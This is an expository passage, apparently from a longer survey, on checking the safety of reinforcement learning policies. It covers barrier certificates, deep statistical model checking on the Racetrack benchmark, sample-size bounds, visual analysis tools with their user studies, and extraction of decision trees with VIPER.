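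A **barrier certificate** can prove that a system is safe for runs of any length without following them step by step. It is a function of the state that is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. If no action of the policy takes this function from zero or more to below zero, the system can never become unsafe.

The narrow corridor from the Racetrack examples has a simple certificate if the road is not slippery. Let B be the number of free cells ahead minus the number the car needs to stop. In that example, the car moves at five cells per step with 18 free cells ahead, so B = 8. Braking leaves B unchanged, because the car uses exactly the cells set aside for stopping. Holding a speed of v lowers B by v, and accelerating lowers it by 2v + 1. In the example, holding the speed lowers B to 3, while accelerating lowers it to −3, after which a crash is inevitable.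 A moving car that starts with B at zero or more therefore never crashes if the network always brakes when B is less than v and never accelerates when B is less than 2v + 1. Both conditions concern single decisions, so the tools described above can check them.

For most systems, nobody can write down such a function, so researchers train a second network as the certificate. They then have to verify that network too, over the whole state space. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it.

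On a slippery road, no certificate can rule out a crash, since the brakes might fail at every step, but it can limit the probability. Suppose a function of the car's state is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, is at least 20 in every crash, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of a crash is then at most 1 in 20. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) trains a network to be a function of this general kind. The method divides the initial region into cells and uses interval arithmetic to check that the function is at most 1 throughout each cell. The result is a guaranteed minimum probability that the system reaches its goal safely.

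### What a yes or no leaves out

Changing the constant in the one-input example from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the policy accelerate for some inputs. A tool might return x = 0.5, where y = 0.1, as a counterexample. This shows that the property fails, but not whether it fails only near that point or over most of the range. The two linear rules show that y is positive exactly when x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which is 20% of the range.

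Methods that find the whole unsafe region do the same for real policies. ProVe, a tool that Corsi and colleagues published in 2021, keeps halving the input ranges until the network's behaviour in each piece is unambiguous. It then reports a *violation rate*, the percentage of the input space in which the policy breaks the rule. Mazouni and colleagues note that this is more informative than a verdict alone, but it doesn't measure how often the policy fails. The car in the example makes the forbidden choice in 90% of its steps if it spends nine steps out of ten with x near 0.5, and never makes it if x stays out of that part of the range. Sampling many runs is the usual way to find out how often failures occur.

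Finding the exact unsafe region is harder than finding one counterexample, because the tool cannot stop at the first failure. In results collected by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on an aircraft-avoidance task called VCAS, while the approximate method RF-ProVe found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Exact methods can also break the region into so many fragments that they fill the computer's memory and people cannot interpret the result.

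An approximation that covers 90% of the unsafe region is probably enough for a developer deciding where to collect more training data. The missing 10% matters more to an approving authority, because a state outside the reported region could still be unsafe. An approximation that encloses every unsafe state would support an approval decision, but it may also include many states in which the policy is safe.

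These answers are also only as good as the property being checked. When the 35 ACAS Xu networks failed the second property in the table, the engineers kept them and accepted that the property had been too strict. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. A property that is too weak is more dangerous, because the tool will report a proof and nobody will have a reason to check further.

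The model can also be wrong, and small differences in it can reverse the result. Gross and Spieker analysed a policy for the video game Crazy Climber that chooses its actions at random according to learned probabilities. The probability of a collision was 1 when the model included these random choices and 0 when it was simplified so that the policy always took its most probable action. Both calculations were exact, but the simplified model did not describe the policy as trained.

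Camera images are especially hard to model. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a controller that uses them to steer a taxiing aircraft. Its designers put an image-generating network in front of the controller to make verification possible. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can produce from those inputs, but not real camera images that it cannot produce, such as one with an unfamiliar vehicle on the taxiway.

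## How does statistical model checking turn a policy into a report people can read?

Estimating to within one percentage point how often a Racetrack policy crashes when the car starts from one cell can take about 18,000 runs. At ten seconds each, watching them would take more than two days without a break, and the map has hundreds of other cells, so a computer should count the crashes.

However, people still have to choose which probabilities to estimate. A policy that keeps the car parked never crashes, so they also need the probability of reaching the goal. They then have to decide whether a 5% risk in one bend is acceptable, and whether to retrain the network, lower the speed limit there or reject the policy. These decisions depend on who uses the road, how bad a crash would be and what a repair costs, none of which is in the model.

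A picture of the results can show the developer where a problem is, which a pass or fail against a fixed limit does not. It can also reveal that the requirement left something out, which people may only discover when they see the results laid out. Until they do, a pass gives little assurance. If the requirement is complete, for example "the crash probability is below 1% from every cell", the computer can report a pass or a fail and nobody needs to look at a picture.

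In deep statistical model checking (DSMC), a program estimates a probability for every starting cell and colours the map accordingly, and people decide what to do about the result. Gros and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* and extended it in their 2022 study.

### From a network to a probability

The method needs an MDP, a trained network and a property. For Racetrack, the MDP is written in JANI, a modelling language that several model checkers can read. The property is either a crash or a safe arrival at the goal.

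A program called modes then simulates runs. At each step, it passes the current state to the network, which returns one of the nine accelerations. The program draws a random number to decide whether the acceleration takes effect or fails, moves the car, and checks the path for walls and the goal line. It stops when the run ends or after 10,000 steps, because a car driving in circles might never finish. It records a 1 if the property held in that run and a 0 if not. The average over many runs is the estimated probability that the property holds.

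Because the network makes every choice, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and each run is a sample from it. The program doesn't use the network's internals, so the same procedure works for a decision tree or a handwritten rule.

Gros and colleagues call DSMC a "straightforward extension" of statistical model checking. Many earlier tools could simulate an MDP, but they chose actions at random. This is of little use on Racetrack, where a driver who accelerates in random directions has less than a 10% chance of reaching the goal from anywhere except right beside it. DSMC instead uses the actions chosen by the network that will drive the car.

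In some models, certain actions are unavailable in certain states. A lift on the top floor cannot go up, but a network might still give "up" the highest score there. In the method of Gros and colleagues, the policy is then *stalled*, meaning that the run moves to an extra state and never leaves it. They decided against using the highest-scoring available action instead, because they wanted the choice of an unavailable action to count as a fault of the network.

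A stalled run neither reaches the goal nor crashes, so stalling lowers the goal probability, but a policy that stalls often can still have a very low crash probability. A tester can detect this by measuring the probability of stalling separately. The problem does not arise on Racetrack, where all nine accelerations are available until the run ends.

### How many runs are enough?

Gros and colleagues require that the estimate be wrong by more than 0.01 with a probability of less than 0.05. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, or the Okamoto bound, gives a number of runs that is always sufficient. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate from n runs, then

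P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,445 runs per starting state.

This number doesn't depend on the true probability, so it wastes runs when nearly all of them end the same way. An adaptive rule can stop earlier. A common one approximates the error with a normal distribution and needs about 1.96²·p(1 − p)/ε² runs, which is 9,604 if half of them crash, 1,825 if 5% crash and 381 if 1% crash.

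The 2022 paper lists several methods that modes offers but does not specify which one the experiments used. The number of runs varied from cell to cell and was highest where some runs crashed and others reached the goal, so modes did not use a fixed 18,445 runs for every cell. An adaptive rule would explain this pattern.

The choice of rule matters most when failures are rare. In *PyDSMC*, a 2025 paper on a newer tool, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues point out that intervals based on the normal approximation contain p the promised 95% of the time only on average over all possible values of p. For a particular value, they can miss it far more often than 5% of the time. If the first 1,000 runs contain no crash, the estimate and the measured variation are both zero, so the calculated interval has no width and the rule ends sampling.

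The paper's own results include such a case. In a grid game with moving obstacles, the tool treated the collision probability as settled after 1,000 runs and reported an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. (Other properties kept the evaluation going for 249,000 runs, so the estimate is better than the rule required.)

If the crash probability is p, the chance that n runs all end without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The correct 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. After 1,000 runs without a crash, the limit is 0.3%, and after 18,445 it is still about 0.016%. *Sound* methods, which guarantee the stated confidence for every value of p, account for the chance that no run crashes even though p is above zero. One of them, the Clopper-Pearson interval, needed about twice as many runs as the normal approximation in the 2025 experiments. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend sound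 methods for safety-critical uses, although their tool does not use them by default.

An error of 0.01 is small enough to find a bend where half of the runs crash, but much too large to show that a car crashes less than once in 100,000 runs. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, or about 1.8 million per starting state with the Hoeffding bound.

The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately. On a map with hundreds of cells, a few estimates may be off by more than 0.01, and nobody can tell which ones. To be 95% confident in all 990 cells of the larger map at once, a tester can divide the permitted error probability of 0.05 by 990. The Hoeffding bound then requires about 53,000 runs per cell, almost three times as many as before.

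### Reading a crash map

Gros and colleagues used DSMC on three tracks, testing the network with the highest training return on each. They started the car at a standstill in every cell and coloured the cell by the probability of crashing from there. On the smallest track, the probabilities were mostly below 0.1, with higher values in the left turn before the goal. On the larger track and on a ring-shaped one, they were above 0.5 over significant parts of the map. An approving authority would have good reason to reject the policies for those two tracks, despite their training returns.

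A dark cell on such a map means that runs *starting* there often crash, though the crash may happen much further along the track. On all three maps, the crash probability generally rises with distance from the goal, which would happen even if every part of the track were equally dangerous. Suppose a track has five bends and the car has a 10% chance of crashing in each one it reaches. The risk is 10% for a run that starts just before the last bend and 41% for a run that starts before all five. The engineer can find a dangerous bend by looking for a sharp change in colour. If the risk is 40% just before a bend and 10% just after it, most of the danger is in the bend.

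The map also does not show whether a better driver could have avoided the crashes. For the stress test with 50% noise on the larger track, Gros and colleagues took the network out of the model and used an exhaustive model checker, mcsta, to calculate the best achievable goal probability from each cell. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line and fell well short of it elsewhere, so the noise alone does not explain the failures.

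The comparison puts the network at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it was trained for a road with 20% noise, while the optimal policy was calculated for a road with 50%. Part of the gap may come from poor training, and part from a driving style that suits a less slippery road. A map of how the best policy for 20% noise performs at 50% could separate the two causes. If that policy also did badly, more training at 20% noise would not help much, and the developer would need to train the network on a more slippery road.

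### Faults that the training curve hides

Developers usually plot the average return during training, and they often keep the network with the highest average. On the larger track, the average return peaked after 90,000 training runs. Gros and colleagues compared the network from that point with the one saved after 70,000. From 70,000 to 90,000 runs, the return rose slightly and so did the overall goal probability, but the goal probability in an area near the start of the track dropped below 0.25.

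An average can hide such a change. In an invented example, the goal probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20 in 5% of the cells and rises from 0.90 to 0.95 in the others, so the average still rises to 0.91. With the map, a developer can see where the policy got worse and start more training runs from there, or go back to the earlier network.

The ring-shaped track revealed a different fault. Gros and colleagues trained one network with runs that always began on the start line, and another with runs that began anywhere on the map. The first network first reached the goal after about 17,000 runs, when it happened to take the lower route. Training then strongly favoured that route, and the network never learned to drive on the upper part of the ring. The second network reached the goal soon after training began and learned to drive on both sides.

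Whether the first network is defective depends on its intended use. If the car always starts on the start line and nothing ever blocks the lower route, it may not matter that the network cannot drive on the upper one, but if the car might start anywhere, the fault is serious. A person has to make this judgement, and a developer who had seen only the training curve would not have known it was needed.

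The 2025 experiments by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues suggest that the training curve can be unreliable even as a measure of the return. They paused training at every step to evaluate the current policy in separate runs. On Racetrack and two other tasks, the training curve mostly lay outside the 95% confidence interval for the true return. They also compared policies on Racetrack and one of the other tasks, and found that the policy from the peak of the training curve was substantially worse than the best policy training had produced.

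The mismatch arises because the curve includes actions that the training program picked at random to explore, it averages only a limited number of runs, and the network changes during those runs. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues also looked for tasks on which the curve was accurate enough and found a few. But a developer cannot know in advance whether a task is one of them, and so still needs a separate evaluation.

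### What the analysis costs

Statistical model checking stores only the current state of a run, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states. Exhaustive tools such as *COOL-MC* (2022), which connects learned policies to the model checker Storm, work only if the model is small enough to build.

To test how DSMC scales to larger problems, Gros and colleagues enlarged the Racetrack map by replacing each cell with a square of 4, 9, 16 or 25 cells, and trained five networks for each map size. The largest version had almost 150 million states. The state counts exceed the number of combinations of position and speed, probably because the model's collision check adds intermediate states.

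The number of runs needed per cell hardly increased with the size of the map. Each run took longer because the car had more cells to cross, so the time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the map's size. The largest map also has 25 times as many cells as the original, so colouring all of it takes a lot of processing time. The whole study used 158,377 hours of processing time, or about 18 years on a single processor. The runs are independent, so a tester with many processors can run them in parallel.

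The quality of the policy also affects how long the analysis takes. A barely trained network nearly always crashes and a well-trained one nearly always reaches the goal, so in both cases a few runs are enough for a good estimate. Networks in between take the longest. At some points in the first bend of one map, a poor network took more than ten times as long to analyse as a good one. The adaptive rule described above would produce this pattern, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. The handwritten policy also needed more runs than the trained network, since it took more risks and its results varied more.

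### Using the results to steer training

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* automates the extra training in weak regions. The method runs DSMC at regular intervals during training to find regions where the network performs badly, then prioritises those regions in later training, according to *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, a web page from CPEC, the research centre behind the Racetrack work.

This also helps with stand-in rewards, because DSMC can measure the goal probability without training on it. The network can therefore keep learning from the easier reward, and the measured goal probability determines where it gets more practice. CPEC reports that the method can significantly improve both the policy's behaviour in critical situations and its performance on the objective developers care about.

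Extra training runs are largely wasted on cells where even the best policy usually fails, so RARE, the successor method from 2025, chooses regions by their regret. It also restores earlier simulation states so that training can resume mid-run. Scherer (2025) notes in a bachelor's thesis on RARE that its effectiveness had been shown only in discrete settings, which leaves out most robots and real cars.

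Repeated evaluation can also make the final result look too good. If a developer evaluates a hundred saved networks and keeps the one with the highest estimate, part of its lead is probably due to luck. The developer should evaluate it again with fresh runs and report the new estimate to the approving authority.

### What the estimates depend on

The error bound covers only sampling error. If accelerations fail 30% of the time on the real road but 20% of the time in the model, more runs will make the estimate for the model more precise without correcting the failure rate. Testers can repeat the analysis at several noise levels, as in the stress test, to see how much the result depends on the assumed level. But they can only vary what the model contains, and basic Racetrack has no other cars, so it can't be used to test how the policy responds to traffic.

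The original form of DSMC also requires a formal model that a computer can run, as Mazouni and colleagues note. MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, makes writing this model more worthwhile because developers can train a policy on the same model they later use to check it. This prevents accidental differences between training and checking. But an error in the model affects both, so the policy may pass the check because it has learned to rely on the error.

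Most tasks that AI researchers use exist only as simulators, without a formal model. PyDSMC works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues tried it on eight simulated tasks, including walking robots and an Atari game. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a new version from March 2026. However, an exhaustive model checker cannot calculate the best possible result from a simulator alone, so the tester loses the comparison that showed whether the network or the road was at fault.

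The 2022 method passes the model's states directly to the network, so it cannot analyze a network that drives using camera images. Gros and colleagues suggest adding a component that produces an image for each state, but leave this to future work. A simulator that already renders images can supply them through PyDSMC, though the estimates then also depend on how closely the rendered images resemble real camera images.

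Every run on the Racetrack maps starts at a standstill, although a car can be in the same cell at up to 225 combinations of horizontal and vertical speed. The maps include the speeds that the policy reaches on its own during a run, but not cases where a human driver hands over control at full speed in the middle of a bend. DSMC can start from such states too, but making a separate map for every combination would take up to 225 times as much computation.

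Racetrack's states are easy to show on a map because they have positions. A robot arm with seven joints or a program that schedules lifts has no natural two-dimensional map. Gros and colleagues consider how to group states in such cases an open question. A poor grouping could hide a fault by averaging a few dangerous states with many safe ones.

Statistical model checking can miss rare events. If a child steps onto the road in one run out of 100,000, there is only a 17% chance that this happens even once in 18,445 runs. Testers can instead start runs at the moment the child steps out, then multiply the crash probability by an estimate of how often children do so. But that estimate has to come from data about real roads, and someone has to think of the scenario first.

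Even accurate numbers can leave the cause of a failure uncertain. In the grid game with moving obstacles, the policy reached the goal in 49% of runs and almost never collided with anything. The average run lasted 112 steps, and the reward formula suggests a limit of 144. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues conclude that the policy often stands still until time runs out. About half of the runs end without a goal or a collision, which suggests that they reach the time limit. But the numbers would be the same if the policy went round in circles, which might need a different repair. Someone would have to look at some of the runs to tell the two faults apart.

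## Do pictures of a policy's behaviour help people find its faults?

Testers often have thousands of runs they could watch, only a few of which end badly. Researchers have therefore built viewers that start with an overview of all the runs and let the user open individual ones. In experiments, these viewers have helped people find failures and made the search less demanding. There is much less evidence that they help people make better decisions about a policy.

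### Three viewers for Racetrack

A DSMC map shows which starting cells are risky. TraceVis, an interactive 3D viewer that the Racetrack researchers presented in 2020, also shows where the cars crash. The user picks a starting velocity, and the viewer draws each cell of the track as a box whose colour and height represent the crash probability from there. It also draws boxes on the walls, whose heights represent the probability of a crash at each spot. If 40% of runs crash, one tall wall box in the second bend points to a local fault, while many low ones along the whole track suggest that the car drives too close to the walls everywhere.

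Runs from the same start differ because the road is slippery, and drawing them all separately would make the picture hard to read. According to the *TraceVis* web page, the viewer groups runs by their route or by where they end, and shows crashes in orange and red and arrivals at the goal in blue. One view plots the runs in space and time. If height represents time, a car that stood still would appear as a vertical line and a circling car as a spiral, so people could use such a view to tell apart the two possible faults of the policy in the grid game. The paper on the tool, *TraceVis* (2021), demonstrates it on Racetrack and presents it as a first step in combining model checking with visualization.

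TraceVis shows what the car did, but not how close the network came to doing something else. In 2022, Groß, Klauck and colleagues, in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, added the network's scores for the nine accelerations. Their tool draws the scores as *glyphs*, small symbols that sit in the cells of the map. The simplest glyph is a raindrop whose tip points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. Another combines all nine scores into a single direction:

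d = (1/9) · Σ ωᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is an acceleration, such as (1, 0), and ωᵢ is its score divided by 100 and clipped to the range −1 to 1. The terms cancel and d is zero if all nine accelerations score 90, but also if all nine score −90 because every choice leads to a crash. The tool draws the same black dot in both cases.

The most detailed symbol, the Q-Glyph, distinguishes these two cases. It has eight spikes, one for each direction, around a central ring that stands for keeping the current velocity. A spike points outwards if the score is positive and inwards if it is negative. The glyph shows only the network's estimates, which can be badly wrong. The rewards in these experiments ranged from −100 to 100, so no correct score could lie outside that range, but some networks produced scores below −1,500. The tool normally cuts these scores off at −100, which makes the glyphs easier to read but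 hides a sign that the estimates are unreliable.

Users can stack the glyphs of several networks in one cell to compare stages of training, discount factors or random seeds. On the Maze map, Groß and colleagues compared the finished network with one saved after 70% of the training. In several places, the earlier network moved toward the goal while the finished one stood still, so they preferred the earlier one. The tool calculates the scores of ten networks for every free cell of this map at 121 velocities in 3.2 seconds. It is this fast because each glyph shows a single decision. Users can click on a glyph to start a run from there and see what follows from the decision.

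Both tools describe a situation by the car's position and velocity. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) says it is very unclear how to extend them to traffic. It introduces a new version of Racetrack with other cars, ice, sand and broken road, and a new viewer for it. The viewer treats a state as *critical* if the car will hit another one within D steps unless at least one of them changes its velocity. A crash has D = 0. Each cell of the map has four rings, for D = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each ring's colour shows the number of critical states for that D. The user can filter the states by speed, nearby traffic or outcome, and then open a full run. Where ice or sand changed a move, the viewer shows the intended position next to the actual one.

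The definition of "critical" determines what the user notices. A wall counts as critical only at the moment of impact, so a car heading for a long wall at five cells per step gets no warning mark, even when it can no longer stop. The colours also show counts rather than rates, so a cell with 10 crashes in 1,000 visits looks worse than one with 8 crashes in 10 visits.

### What happened when people used them

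Groß and colleagues tested the glyph tool with 20 people who already knew about MDPs, policies and neural network training. The participants used the tool for one to two hours. They took multiple-choice questions about individual policies, and 84% of their answers were correct. They then looked for regions where further training had made a policy worse. They identified 80% correctly when the researchers suggested candidate regions, and 95% of their answers were correct when they had to find such regions themselves.

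The second figure may be higher because a person who searches freely can name the most obvious region and ignore the doubtful ones. It also excludes the regions that a participant overlooked, which matter most for an approval decision.

In another task, participants chose the best discount factor from nine options. About 81% chose one of the two values that the researchers considered good, compared with 22% for random guessing, so the glyphs evidently conveyed useful information. But the paper describes no comparison group, so people with the same training might have done just as well with a plain crash map. Most participants (55%) preferred the simple raindrops, while 30%, mainly the more experienced, preferred the Q-Glyphs. Participants found the stacks hardest to read.

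The 2025 study did have a comparison group. Gros and colleagues recruited 68 students on campus and gave half of them the full viewer and the other half a plainer one. The plainer viewer drew the runs and marked where noise had occurred, but it had no overview and did not show velocities or accelerations or highlight critical situations.

In the first part, the students had 20 minutes to classify situations that the researchers had selected. They had to decide whether each situation was critical, whether the car crashed, and whether the cause was an avoidable mistake, noise or something else. The group with the full viewer did better on all but one question, but none of the differences was significant at the 95% level (the lowest p-value was 0.08). The paper's introduction nevertheless claims that users of the tool were better at classifying situations.

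This part of the study was too small to rule out a benefit. With 34 people in each group and about half answering correctly, the groups would have to differ by roughly 24 percentage points on a question for the difference to be significant. Some of the classes are also easy to confuse. The paper labels its own example an unavoidable accident in one place and an accident caused by noise in another. This may be a slip, but a crash can easily fit both classes.

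In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find one example of each of seven classes and explain their choices. Those with the full viewer gave about 15% more correct answers than those with the plainer one. They also correctly explained 90.14% of their correct answers, which Gros and colleagues describe as a 22% improvement. These results were significant at the 99% level. The effect was medium-sized for correct answers and large for correct answers with a correct explanation.

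The task suited the full viewer because five of the seven classes were critical situations, which this viewer highlights in red. The other group had to work out the car's speed from its previous position. Engineers would benefit from this help too, but the experiment mainly shows that people find situations more easily when software marks them. It does not show that they would notice a fault the software leaves unmarked, such as the car regularly braking too late for walls.

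The participants were students, and none of them had to approve a real system. A professional certifier would know more about driving hazards but might also get more out of the plainer viewer, so the other viewer's advantage could be smaller or larger. The students also knew which seven kinds of situation to look for, whereas a certifier has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether anything is left to find. The software and study materials are public as *PGTG Trace Viewer for Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behaviour* (2025), so another team could repeat the experiment with working engineers.

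### Selecting a few telling moments

Instead of an overview, a program can show a short film of the moments that matter most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the difference between the network's highest and lowest scores for the available actions. On an open stretch of road where the scores range from 55 to 60, the importance is 5. In front of a wall, where braking scores 60 and accelerating −40, it is 100. The program ran each policy 50 times, kept the five most important states, and added the steps around each one to make clips of 40 steps.

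The most important states may all be alike, in which case five clips show little more than one clip would. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the film and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. A less important but different scene can therefore stay in the film.

Amir and Amir tested the films on three Pac-Man players that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people, recruited online, saw films of two players at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. Their odds of choosing the better player were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from random moments, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best player with the worst, apparently because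 the best one took more risks at the start. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds of a correct choice between the two most similar players were about four times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version, but there was no significant difference for the other pairs.

People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the first experiment, participants compared the 400-game and 2,000-game players more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers find a short film sufficient because they do not know what it left out.

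For quality assurance, the main weakness is that the method picks the film's scenes using the policy's own scores. Suppose a network has never learned that a wall is dangerous and, in front of it, gives the nine accelerations scores ranging from 70 to 75. The importance is only 5, so the film will probably omit the moment when the car makes its fatal mistake. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak players may fail to recognize important states, and suggest combining the scores of several players. They also want films to show how likely each scene is, so that viewers do not give a single dramatic event too much weight.

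Viewers must also guess what the policy does between the clips. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) reports that people may guess in different ways in different contexts, and that choosing clips to match how they guess sometimes improves their guesses. Later methods add information to the clips. Saulières lists some that mark the parts of the image that influenced the network, and others that split the expected reward into its components.

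*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaces video summaries with text. Its program turns 50 runs into written descriptions, which a language model then summarizes. In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video summary, but the text and video groups did not differ significantly in matching a summary to a video of the right policy. Experts who checked the text supported about 82% of its points, counting partial matches as half. Some participants liked that the text explained *why* the policy acted as it did, but these explanations were guesses, because the language model was given only observations, actions and rewards.

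A display can also help people who don't strongly prefer it. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people gave better answers to questions about how several agents coordinated with a new kind of summary than with a flowchart-like display, but they showed only a limited preference for the summary. Asking engineers which display they like is therefore a poor way to find out which one helps them.

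### Systems without a natural map

Many systems have no flat map like Racetrack's. Groß and colleagues argue that position and velocity are still central to the safety of many physical systems. Even if a vehicle has many other variables, an engineer can use these two to find a suspicious region and then examine it more closely. They accept that a vehicle's internal state and the behaviour of other vehicles will require further methods.

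This is a good reply for cars and factory robots, but averaging results by position can still hide the cause of a failure. Suppose 1,000 runs pass through one cell of the map. An oncoming car is present in 10 of them, and 8 of those 10 end in a crash. The cell's crash rate is 0.8%, which may look acceptable, although the policy crashes in 80% of the runs with an oncoming car. Filters like those in the 2025 viewer can separate the two cases if the user thinks to filter by traffic.

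For other systems, software can arrange the states by similarity. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) do this in *VISITOR*, using the network's observations and internal activity. They report that, in an evaluation with eight experts, the tool helped to identify states of interest and compare policies.

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on a real robot arm. Its program feeds the recorded runs through the part of the policy that processes observations, and groups similar stretches of behaviour. Each group, such as "grasps the bowl", becomes a node in a diagram, and arrows show how often one behaviour led to another, to success or to failure. A node's colour shows the share of runs through it that succeeded. A vision-language model writes the captions, and the user can click on a node to watch its videos.

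Eighteen participants studied 60 runs of each of three tasks: setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking. For each task, they decided which extra demonstrations the robot should learn from. They used the diagram for one task and a video browser for another. For the last task they could choose either, and 16 of the 18 chose the diagram. The diagram reduced the time pressure they felt by 40.3% and their effort by 37.6%.

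The researchers had already retrained the robot on 30 extra demonstrations for each option, so they could compare each participant's choice with the best option. Participants chose about as well with the diagram as with the videos. This test is more demanding than those in the Racetrack studies because it measures whether the chosen repair works. However, no option made a significant difference on the cooking task, so a better display could hardly have improved decisions there. A study of 18 people could also miss a moderate benefit on the other two tasks.

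Merging similar behaviour can hide a cause, just as averaging over a map can. Suppose a robot grasps a bowl from above in 50 runs and from the side in 50 others, then carries it to the tray in the same way. Every run with the grasp from above succeeds, and every run with the grasp from the side fails. If the diagram has one node for carrying, half of the runs through it succeed and half fail, so the outcome looks random at that point. Bauer and colleagues propose a tree instead, in which runs with different histories stay on separate branches. The tree avoids this error but can grow very large.

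The similarity measure can also hide the causes of faults. The diagram normally relies on how the policy processes its observations. If the policy barely distinguishes a full bowl from an empty one, the program may group the two together, even if the robot spills the full one.

### Failures that never reach the screen

To keep the tree readable, the tool removes branches that fewer than 2% of the runs followed. One run out of 60 is 1.7%, so a failure that happened once, on a branch of its own, disappears from the default view. This makes sense for developers who want to repair the most common failures first, but an approving authority would need to see that branch.

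Often the recorded runs do not include a rare failure, so a viewer cannot display it. A failure with a probability of 1% per run has a 55% chance of not occurring in 60 runs. Viewers are more useful for rare failures when software searches for those failures first.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies this approach to the driving software of a commercial vehicle. One of its methods, adaptive stress testing, trains a second policy to disturb the simulation so that the car crashes. This second policy produced a collision in all 100 runs on new variations of a scene in which another car cuts in. The paper then condenses 300 failures with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. Replaying these patterns reproduced failures in every scenario tested, so an engineer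 can start with a few typical disturbances instead of 300 recordings.

The disturbances were chosen to cause crashes, so the 100 collisions in 100 runs do not mean that the car is likely to crash on the road. Such searches also find some collisions that are not the software's fault. Another search method in the same paper produced nine collisions in 300 runs, and the paper classes four of them as unavoidable. The analysis could also miss an unusual kind of failure, because one that occurred in only 3 of the 300 recordings would contribute little to the main patterns.

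## Can a policy be rewritten in a form that people can read and machines can check?

A viewer can only show what happened in recorded runs. A decision tree, by contrast, gives the policy's action for every possible state, in a form that people can read. It is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. The following tree drives a car down the narrow Racetrack corridor:

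- Are fewer than 10 cells free ahead? If so, brake.
- Otherwise, is the speed 3 or less? If so, accelerate. If not, keep the speed.

Each question and each action is a *node*, so this tree has five nodes. The three nodes that hold actions are its *leaves*.

A computer can check the tree one leaf at a time, because each leaf covers a simple block of states and has a single action. Suppose the road is not slippery and the car starts at a speed of 4 or less, with enough room to stop. If it brakes, it still has enough room to finish stopping. The tree accelerates only at speeds up to 3 with at least 10 free cells, so in the worst case the car reaches speed 4 with 6 cells left, exactly the 3 + 2 + 1 it needs to stop. The tree keeps the speed unchanged only at 4 with at least 10 free cells, which also leaves at least 6, so the car never crashes. If the second question were "is the speed 4 or less?",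 a car at speed 4 with 10 free cells would accelerate to 5 and have 5 cells left, but need 10 to stop.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train directly on rewards. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. After 200,000 training runs, the tree scored 104 out of 200. Their own algorithm, VIPER, starts from a trained network and teaches a tree to imitate it:

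1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Query the network for its action in each of these states, and add the states and actions to a growing dataset.
3. Give each state a weight: the network's score for its best action minus its score for the worst. Draw a training set from the data, in which states with higher weights appear more often.
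4. Train a new tree on this set with a standard algorithm, and go back to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds (80 for the video game Pong), VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

When the tree runs in step 1, it makes mistakes and reaches states the network would have avoided. The network's actions in those states give the tree examples of recovery, which are rare in a skilled demonstrator's own runs.

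The weight in step 3 is the same quantity HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick scenes for its films, so VIPER also gives little weight to dangers the network has never learned to recognize.

Bastani and colleagues construct an example to show why plain agreement with the network is a poor target. A policy that differs from the network only in the state where it must turn towards the reward earns nothing, while another that differs in almost every state earns nearly the maximum. Weighting the states also made the trees much smaller in Pong, where VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER, the older method it builds on, needed 7,967. VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

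### What the 2018 proofs covered

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Score | What the check covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | perfect | how far five states can change before the action does |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | perfect | the player never loses |
| Cart-pole | 3 | perfect | the pole stays up for 10 steps |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 (network: 4,189) | nothing |

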